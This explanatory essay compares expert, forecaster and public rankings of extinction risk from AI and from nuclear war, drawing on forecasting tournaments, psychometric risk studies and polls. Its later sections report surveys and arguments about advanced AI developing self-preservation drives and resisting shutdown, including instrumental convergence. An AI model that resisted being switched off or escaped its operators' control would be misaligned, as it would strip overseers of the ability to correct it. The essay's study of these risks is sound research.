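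Some forecasters who started from zero used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. It divides three by the number of times the event could have happened, and the true rate is unlikely to be higher than the result. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that upper limit is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be around 95%, so the rule excludes very little. Forecasters needed other evidence to get from 95% down to 4% or 8%.

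Many participants used near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, to estimate the risk of nuclear war. A forecaster can count the close calls, guess how likely each was to end in war, and add up the results. But the estimate depends on which events count as close calls, and governments may still be keeping some of them secret. Participants with higher forecasts gave more weight to near misses and to the poor decisions leaders made during them. Participants also argued over whether Russia's war in Ukraine and tensions between China and the United States had made the 2020s unusually dangerous, or whether recent news made the danger look greater than it was.

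Nuclear winter was another source of disagreement. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some suspected that researchers who campaigned for arms control had exaggerated the danger, though one team admitted that frightening results might equally have led researchers to campaign. The nuclear experts' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

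On AI, the teams debated whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and have both the means and a motive to kill on a huge scale. The more worried forecasters pointed to rapid recent progress and expected people to give AI control over important systems because it would be efficient. The less worried thought that progress might need new breakthroughs, that regulators would step in, and that people would recognise the danger of handing over control.

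AI experts and superforecasters differed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its consequences. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain their disagreement about risk, because superforecasters seemed to expect society to absorb new abilities gradually and under regulation.

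The wording of a question may explain an apparent finding that forecasts of extinction from AI depend heavily on when advanced AI arrives. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour or transform society just as deeply, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 6%. Hadshar compares these answers with the same respondents' earlier figures for AI extinction, 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction in general, with no cause named. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%, so the apparent increase would have occurred even if respondents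 had simply repeated their earlier answers.

Karger and colleagues report that the two groups' arguments did little to change each other's forecasts over four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the early record does not favour either group's ranking.

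### Separating pessimism from rank order

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave AI a high probability of causing disaster also tended to give high probabilities to nuclear weapons and biological threats. A high figure for AI is therefore weak evidence that someone ranks AI first. For example, a pessimist might give nuclear war a 20% chance and AI a 10% chance, while an optimist gives them 0.5% and 1%. The pessimist's probability for AI is ten times the optimist's, but the pessimist still ranks nuclear war higher.

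For extinction, the experts' medians were about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and about eight times for AI. General pessimism among the experts could explain this, since it would raise both estimates by a similar factor. For catastrophe, however, the experts' figure was twice as high for nuclear weapons but almost six times as high for AI. The AI experts must therefore have had some further reason to worry about AI, and this extra concern puts AI first in the experts' row.

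The experts were not gloomier about every risk. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger notes that historical data on asteroid strikes makes that risk easier to estimate. He takes the agreement as a sign that experts aren't just bad at handling small probabilities.

People who worry more about one risk tend to worry more about others, for at least two possible reasons, and Karger doesn't think the tournament can distinguish between them. Some people may be temperamentally too pessimistic or too optimistic. Or the risks may be connected, because institutions that handle one danger badly are likely to handle others badly, and because advances in AI could make nuclear or biological attacks more likely. If the second explanation is right, someone who raises their estimate for AI should also raise their estimate for nuclear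 war, and the order might not change.

### Toby Ord's estimates

Before the tournament, the most cited estimates came from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. His definition of existential catastrophe, like Bostrom's, includes outcomes that people survive. Karger and a colleague planned the tournament partly to see whether other experts would give similar numbers, since Ord is not a specialist in every risk on the list.

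Ord estimates the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at five times that from nuclear war. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, but the figures in the same post give different ratios for AI and nuclear war. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Ord's figure for AI includes takeovers that people survive.

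Ord disagrees with the superforecasters almost entirely about AI, for which his estimate is 26 times theirs, so general pessimism doesn't explain his ranking. His 0.1% for nuclear war is close to their 0.074% and well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%, although he was estimating a broader outcome over twenty more years.

### A larger survey of nuclear experts

Thirteen people are too few to represent nuclear experts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters in two surveys between March and August 2024. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked people to nominate both colleagues who agreed with them and colleagues who disagreed. Participants spent a median of nine hours on the surveys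 and received an average of $525, plus any prizes for accuracy and good reasoning.

The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert gave this a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. Members of the public gave 10%, but the researchers had originally recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world affairs, so they don't represent the public as a whole.

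Ten million deaths is a much lower threshold than the tournament's, which was about 800 million. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of an event one-eightieth as deadly by 2045. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the smaller event should be considerably more likely even with five fewer years. The participants were not all the same people, and the superforecasters may have become less worried after the first months of the war in Ukraine passed without nuclear use. Even so, an error of a factor of two in the nuclear figures would be enough to erase the gap by which superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe, though not the fivefold gap by which they rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

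The survey's estimates of nuclear risk could also change quickly with events. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert put the chance of such a conflict at 5%. Experts gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

Earlier surveys gave higher probabilities for smaller events. In a 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 at 29%, and 23 non-experts put it at 30%. In 2005, 79 specialists in security and the spread of nuclear weapons gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none happened. These forecasts included the use of a single weapon, so they aren't comparable to a 12% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

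### AI researchers and more recent estimates

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover the risk from AI but not the risk from nuclear war. In one such survey, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. Most of the researchers they invited did not reply. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is somewhat higher than the 3% that AI experts gave in the tournament, but the survey question covered a wider range of outcomes and had no deadline.

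In late 2025, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people (the tournament's threshold) before 2100. This forecast, shown alongside will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, lies between the tournament's 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Hadshar's earlier list includes a Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction from AI, so three years of rapid progress in AI seem to have made little difference to Metaculus forecasts. However, anyone can join Metaculus, and different people may have made the two forecasts.

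Individual specialists' views vary much more widely. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, writes in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war are more real and tangible concerns than AI. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, said in September 2026, speaking about AI, that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was more than 10%. The 2022 tournament's AI experts had given extinction from AI a 1.1% chance by 2050. Hubinger would rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of extinction only if he gave nuclear war more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, which is about eighteen times the nuclear experts' median for the rest of the century.

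## Do dread and novelty explain the difference?

Dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, deadly and frightening, helps explain why people worry about both nuclear war and AI. It explains less well why most of the public puts nuclear war first. AI's novelty probably keeps it lower on the public's list, because people struggle to picture a disaster that has no precedent, but the evidence for this is indirect.

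The ideas of dread and novelty come from the psychometric paradigm, a research method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. Psychologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Cars kill far more people than nuclear power does, for example, but nuclear power often feels less safe.

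### What people rated

In the founding study, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave a questionnaire to 76 people in Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, or their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

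Participants in both studies considered the same 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged how likely each was to kill people. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky as that item. The others judged benefits in the same way.

Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Three covered how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how new it is. Three covered whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it at a gut level. The last three covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, and whether personal skill can prevent it.

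Neither AI nor nuclear war was on the list, so any conclusion about them from these two studies depends on how similar they are to the hazards people rated.

### From ratings to dimensions

An example with invented numbers shows how researchers get from ratings to dimensions. Suppose three people rate their dread of bicycles at 1, 2 and 3. The researcher averages those answers to get 2, then does the same for every other pairing of hazard and quality. With four hazards and four qualities, the averages might look like this:

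| Average rating (1 to 7) | Dread | Fatality | Newness | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Passenger jets | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A new food additive | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| A laboratory-made virus | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means two qualities rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The results form a correlation matrix.

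| | Dread | Fatality | Newness | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatality | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Newness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Poor understanding | 0 | −0.20 | 0.89 | 1 |

Ratings of dread and fatality are correlated, as are ratings of newness and poor understanding, but the two pairs are only weakly correlated with each other. The four ratings therefore contain only about as much information as two independent ratings would.

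Factor analysis finds such patterns when there are too many qualities to compare by eye. The version that Fox-Glassman and Weber used first finds the weighted sum of the qualities that captures the most variation among hazards. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. These sums are the factors, and in the invented example two of them capture 95% of the variation.

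The researcher can also rotate the two factors, like the axes of a map, without changing how much of the variation they capture together. After a 45-degree turn in this example, the first factor correlates at 0.97 with both dread and fatality and hardly at all with the other two qualities. The second correlates at 0.97 with both newness and poor understanding. The researcher could reasonably call the factors "dread" and "novelty", but choosing those names is a matter of judgement.

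People's actual ratings don't always divide neatly into dread and novelty. In 1978 the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%, and gut-level dread was related about equally to both. Fischhoff and his colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The division was clearer in 2013, when one factor combined dread, catastrophe, lack of control and, less strongly, fatality and involuntary exposure. The other combined newness, delayed harm and poor understanding.

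Later studies by the same group found a clearer division, and the names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" became standard. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, presented this research as a way for regulators to anticipate how the public would respond to a hazard.

### Where nuclear hazards fell

Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions in 1978. In 2013 it still had the highest average ratings of the 30 items for dread (5.28 out of 7) and for the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal (5.71). Its rating for killing many people at once (5.97) was just below that of commercial aviation (6.00).

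Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts seemed to judge risk mostly by how many people a hazard kills in an average year, while the public also considered qualities such as the potential for catastrophe.

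Slovic and his co-authors also drew a larger map, based on 18 qualities and many more hazards. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste were high on both dread and novelty. Fallout from nuclear weapons was also above the middle on both, but closer to it on novelty. Fallout is invisible and slow to act, unlike blast and fire, so its position is only a rough guide to how people would have rated nuclear war as a whole.

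People may dread nuclear power partly because they associate it with nuclear weapons. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that medical X-rays also expose people to radiation but do not inspire the same dread. It suggests that the association with the bomb makes nuclear power seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Some opponents of nuclear power expected a reactor accident to kill hundreds of thousands of people or even millions, a toll more like that of a war. If that explanation is right, people presumably dread nuclear war at least as much as nuclear power.

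### Where AI might fall

Recent research includes AI, but mostly without the original nine scales. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a data set covering 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. The researchers tested whether embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, could replace psychometric ratings in predicting how risky people think something is. They built some embeddings from large bodies of text and others from the words people associate with each risk. A model that combined the two types was about as accurate as the psychometric ratings, and it also captured emotional and frequency-related aspects of risk that the ratings missed.

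This result weakens the case for treating dread and novelty as the basic components of perceived risk. If the words people associate with a hazard predict its perceived risk about as well as the nine qualities do, those qualities may be one of several ways to describe the same underlying attitudes.

*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more detailed German study of AI, in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 1,100 people chosen to reflect the national population in age, gender and region. Each participant read 15 of 71 short scenarios, chosen at random, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it seemed to them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it was overall.

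On average, participants saw more risk than benefit. They rated scenarios about warfare, life-and-death decisions and surveillance of private life as highly risky, and help with everyday tasks and conversation support for elderly people as relatively safe. A single rating for "AI" would average these together, so it could look moderate even if people greatly feared some uses. Slovic and his co-authors had met a similar problem with nuclear power and divided it into more specific hazards, such as waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents. They found much the same dimensions as before, which suggests that researchers could safely divide AI into specific hazards too.

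Participants' ratings of how likely a scenario was had little or no relationship to their ratings of how risky it was, so a high risk rating for AI doesn't mean that people expect the harm to happen. Ratings of AI's risks in the next ten years also don't measure how much people fear extinction. Older Germans rated the scenarios as riskier than younger ones did, but in YouGov's 2023 poll, younger Americans were more concerned than older ones about AI ending humanity. The two surveys covered different countries as well as asking different questions, but the contrast is a reason not to use one kind of rating in place of the other.

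Perceived benefit was a better predictor than perceived risk of whether participants considered a scenario good or bad overall. Dread and novelty leave out benefits, which are obvious for AI but hard to think of for a nuclear war. Those benefits could make people more favourable to AI without making it seem safer. Across the 30 items in the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no relationship between perceived benefit and perceived risk.

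The best test would have the same people rate an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war on the same qualities. None of the results above come from such a comparison. The Basel list includes both AI and nuclear energy, but ratings of nuclear energy are a poor substitute for ratings of nuclear war. The explanation therefore has to be inferred from studies of other hazards.

### Dread is high for both

Dread predicts perceived risk better than novelty does. Slovic and his co-authors analysed ratings of the 30 hazards by 95 members of the public. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with how much people dreaded a hazard and 0.71 with how likely they thought it was to be fatal. An AI catastrophe and a nuclear war would both kill enormous numbers of people, so judging by dread, both should cause a lot of concern.

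YouGov's 2023 poll asked about nuclear weapons and AI "ending" humanity, which makes the two outcomes equally deadly. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons than about AI, and differences in severity shouldn't explain that gap unless respondents ignored the wording. People may think nuclear war is more likely, or believe they have less control over it. They may also feel more gut-level dread of it. That would fit Rethink Priorities' finding that most Americans worried little about AI in daily life, but there is no matching figure for nuclear war.

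Another problem is that the psychometric studies mostly analyse ratings averaged across people. Suppose three people rate their dread of passenger jets at 5, 6 and 7, and the jets' riskiness at 6, 5 and 6. They rate their dread of bicycles at 1, 2 and 3, and the bicycles' riskiness at 2, 1 and 2. On average, jets are both more dreaded and rated riskier, so dread seems to predict perceived risk perfectly. But for each hazard, the person with the most dread sees no more risk than the person with the least.

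Slovic and his co-authors checked whether this happened in their own data. For each hazard, they calculated the correlation between how much people dreaded it and how risky they considered it. The table compares these correlations with the ones across hazards.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards | Across people, average hazard | Across people, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
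| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Potential for catastrophe | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| How well exposed people know the risk | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| How well science knows the risk | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For dread, that share is 46% across hazards. Across people, it is only about 4% for the average hazard and 6% for nuclear power. So dread predicts fairly well which hazards people fear most on average, but it is a poor predictor of who will fear a particular hazard most.

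The researchers replied that one careless answer can distort an individual's ratings but has little effect on an average. They added that people use scales differently, and some avoid extreme numbers even when they feel strongly. The researchers had adjusted the ratings to reduce this problem. They also pointed out that if nearly everyone dreads a hazard equally, dread can't predict who considers it riskier, even if it is why they all fear it.

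Slovic and his co-authors also cited a study of nuclear power by Gardner and colleagues, who sought out people with different opinions. The 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants, students and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships that earlier researchers had found by comparing hazards also appeared in comparisons between these people. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that their own analysis gave the theory "modest support" at the level of individuals.

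The replies show that the low correlations may understate the role of dread, but not by how much. This matters because there are two differences to explain. The average member of the public ranks nuclear war above AI, which is a difference between hazards. AI specialists rank AI first when the public doesn't, which is a difference between people, and the evidence that dread explains it is much weaker.

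The older findings about experts don't settle the second question either. Experts in the original studies could judge hazards by annual deaths, but no such figures exist for human extinction. AI specialists have to rely on arguments about what future systems might do, and it is unclear whether their judgements are as independent of dread as those of the earlier experts.

### Novelty could push AI up or down

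Novelty could raise or lower concern about AI. People may fear AI more because nobody fully understands what it could do, or less because they have no images or past disasters to draw on, whereas for nuclear war they can think of Hiroshima.

The ratings give some support to the second prediction. Across the 30 hazards in the 2013 study, whose average risk scores ranged from 17 to 77, perceived risk rose by 4.4 points with each step up the dread dimension and fell by 4.5 with each step up the novelty dimension. In the older data, people also saw slightly more risk in hazards they considered well understood (the correlations of 0.24 in the table).

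But the unfamiliar hazards on the list were mostly mild. Food colouring, preservatives and X-rays scored high on novelty, while handguns and firefighting scored low. In 2013, the correlation between how little exposed people knew about a risk and how likely it was to be fatal was −0.67. Hardly anything on the list was both poorly understood and extremely deadly, as an AI catastrophe would be. People's limited fear of unfamiliar food additives is therefore weak evidence about how they would see an AI that might kill everyone.

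The parts of the novelty dimension can also affect perceived risk in opposite directions. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine qualities at once to predict perceived risk, hazards seemed riskier if they were newer, but safer if the people exposed to them knew less about them. These estimates are unstable because the nine qualities overlap and the study covered only 30 hazards, so neither result deserves much confidence. Still, they are a reason not to treat "new" and "poorly understood" as the same thing when predicting how people will react to AI.

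For nuclear power, comparing individuals even shows the opposite pattern. People who thought its risks were poorly known to those exposed tended to consider it riskier (a correlation of 0.24). Similarly, someone who thinks nobody understands AI could be more worried about it than someone who thinks engineers have it under control, even if novelty lowers concern about AI on average.

Other experiments suggest why a lack of images might make a danger seem smaller. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples are easy to remember or imagine. They cite research finding that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen.

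They also describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some saw six named categories of problem plus "all other problems". Others saw the diagram with three of the named categories removed, and should have counted those problems under "all other problems". In one version, the share of failures students assigned to that category should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced car mechanics did almost as badly.

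Estimating the chance of extinction from AI is a harder version of this task. Nuclear war has a familiar sequence of events, in which leaders quarrel, missiles fly and cities burn. Few people could describe how an AI system would kill everyone, and the students' mistake suggests that people would give too little weight to routes they couldn't describe. This bias would make extinction from AI seem less likely than it should, though the correct probability could still be low.

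Talking about a danger can make it easier to imagine. In the 1970s, leading biologists publicly warned of remote risks from recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to an account quoted in *Facts vs. Fears*, scarier scenarios got more publicity, and people often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. *Facts vs. Fears* concludes that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows.

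These findings suggest that novelty keeps AI low in people's rankings until someone describes the danger, and that concern can then rise quickly. In the British polls, about twice as many people chose AI from a list as wrote it down unprompted. This fits the pattern, though embarrassment or other differences between the polls may also explain the gap.

Novelty also affects what people conclude from an accident. Slovic and his co-authors asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning of worse to come, for each of 30 hazards. The answers correlated 0.71 with novelty, 0.58 with dread, and 0.92 with the two combined. Slovic's team used this to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation. Novelty can therefore keep concern about a hazard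 low for years, then greatly increase it after a minor accident.

Evidence on whether familiarity reduces fear of AI is mixed. Germans who knew more about AI were less likely to see the scenarios as threatening, but frequent AI users in YouGov's 2023 poll were more concerned about extinction. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so existing attitudes could have determined who used AI.

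Overall, the data modestly support the prediction that novelty lowers the public's ranking of AI. The experiments on imagination are better evidence for it than the ratings, because the ratings depend on a list of mostly mild hazards, but none of the experiments was about AI.

### Do the qualities cause the fear?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that dread or novelty causes people to see a hazard as risky. Someone who already fears nuclear power might rate it as uncontrollable and catastrophic because of that fear. The dread scale also asks whether people feel a gut-level dread of the hazard, and using that answer to explain why they find it risky is nearly circular.

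The scales may also suggest concerns that people didn't have before. People expressed concern about harm to future generations when psychometric surveys asked about it, but respondents didn't mention it when two researchers asked open-ended questions about dangerous industrial sites. Slovic and his co-authors acknowledged this difference. They saw fixed scales as a strength only if the researcher has chosen all the qualities that matter, and they recommended combining several methods.

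An alternative to having people rate hazards on set qualities is to ask them how similar two hazards are and let them decide which qualities matter. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky did this with 18 hazards and got a different map from the one based on ratings. For example, people considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the set qualities were very different. On this view, AI's position would depend on what it reminds people of. They might put it close to nuclear war if they think of it as a kind of weapon, but would not if they think of office software.

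Nuclear power's history also suggests that a change in one quality need not change a hazard's ranking. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power fell from first to tenth of 30 items on the novelty dimension, as people came to see its risks as better known, but it still ranked second for perceived risk in 2013, behind handguns. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were small and drawn from different populations. If the pattern is real, people got used to nuclear power without seeing it as much safer than other hazards, and the same could happen with AI.

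An experiment could separate causes from consequences better than more ratings would. Slovic and his co-authors proposed inventing hazards with different combinations of qualities and asking people how risky each one was. Because the researcher would set the qualities, respondents' fears couldn't have produced them. Slovic's team admitted that some combinations might not exist in reality and that abstract descriptions are hard to judge.

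They also suggested changing a hazard's name while keeping its qualities the same. Researchers could describe a disaster with a fixed death toll, amount of warning and level of scientific understanding, then tell half the participants that nuclear weapons caused it and the other half that AI did. If people still considered the nuclear version riskier, the difference would have to come from something the description left out, such as what the word "nuclear" brings to mind.

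## Does perceived control push AI up or down the list?

Beliefs about control can push AI up or down the list, depending on what people think is under control. Someone who calls a danger controllable may mean that they can personally avoid it, that somebody can prevent it, or that the technology will keep obeying its operators. Nuclear war and AI differ most on the last of these. AI experts who doubt that people could switch off a misbehaving system tend to worry more about AI than other experts do, but most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Researchers have mostly measured these beliefs for one risk at a time, so we can only infer how they affect the ranking.

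### Avoidance, prevention and command

The psychometric surveys that count lack of control as part of dread mostly measured whether people thought personal skill could prevent a harm. That question suits bicycle accidents better than wars. An individual can do little about either a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Everyday AI may seem more avoidable than it is because people can refuse to use a chatbot, but refusing doesn't protect them from a dangerous system that somebody else builds.

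People who rank these risks mostly depend on others to prevent them. A handful of governments can prevent nuclear war by not starting one, while preventing an AI catastrophe would probably take both governments and companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Most people presumably think such measures would help. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many may believe that these leaders could prevent a disaster but doubt that they will.

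A nuclear missile stays in its silo until somebody orders its launch, while the central worry about AI is a system that acts against its operators. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. It excludes accidental and unauthorised detonations unless they lead to such an attack, so a nuclear war by this definition always involves a human decision.

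The decision to launch can still be a mistake. In several of the model's 14 scenarios, a false alarm prompts leaders to launch a first strike that they believe is retaliation. The weapons would work as ordered, and millions of people would die because of the leaders' mistake.

People may also order a strike for poor reasons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the ground war or shorten it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The forecast of American military deaths in the ground war varied between participants, from 100 to 40,000, and those who saw higher forecasts were more willing to use the bomb.

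Their choices also depended on how the numbers compared. A strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero got more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. The researchers also warn that people appalled by a strike that kills thousands may accept it as a lesser evil once they see an option that kills millions. The participants were paid volunteers on a survey website, and a president with advisers might choose differently. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a human order as a safeguard.

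### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent?

AI experts disagree about whether people will keep control of advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. They rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI.

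Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expect future AIs to have no goals of their own, think they can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

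These clusters group statements, so they don't show that experts divide into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, the answers to two statements share only about 6% of their variation, so many respondents could have held some beliefs from each cluster.

The table shows how many respondents agreed with four of the statements before the reading, and each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

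| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

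Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives, but they were far more doubtful about the off switch. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether people could stop advanced AI than about what it will try to do. Views on the off switch also correlated with views on policy. People who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8.

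Despite these differences, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can deserve concern even if people exaggerate it.

Many respondents did not know the main theoretical argument for expecting AI to resist control. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals whatever their final goals are. For example, an AI system whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off. According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of the concept. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while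 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives anyway, so some must have accepted the conclusion without knowing the term.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain much of the scepticism. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Reading one of the warnings changed opinions very little. A short text is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

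The sample is another reason for caution. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported the survey. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The contrast over the off switch is large, but replacing a few respondents with others could have changed it considerably.

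Field's survey suggests why two AI specialists might rank AI and nuclear war differently, though it didn't ask about nuclear war and so can't show how anyone ranked them. A specialist who thinks AI will always be a tool would expect it to kill on a huge scale only if people misuse it or make a serious mistake, much as with nuclear weapons. One who thinks AI might escape its operators' control has an additional reason to put AI first, because even careful people with good intentions could then cause a catastrophe.

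### Do people fear the machine or its users?

Most Americans seem closer to the "tool" view: 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans misusing AI, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Respondents had to choose, so the 52% includes people who also fear autonomous agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least a quarter of all respondents must have had that concern and still worried more about misuse.

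An AI that always obeys doesn't reassure someone who mainly fears misuse, because the danger comes from the people giving the orders. The same is true of nuclear weapons, so the ranking may depend on whether the person trusts the people who control AI less than those who control the warheads. Quinnipiac's finding about company leaders suggests that the people who control AI would do badly in this comparison, but the poll has no matching question about nuclear commanders.

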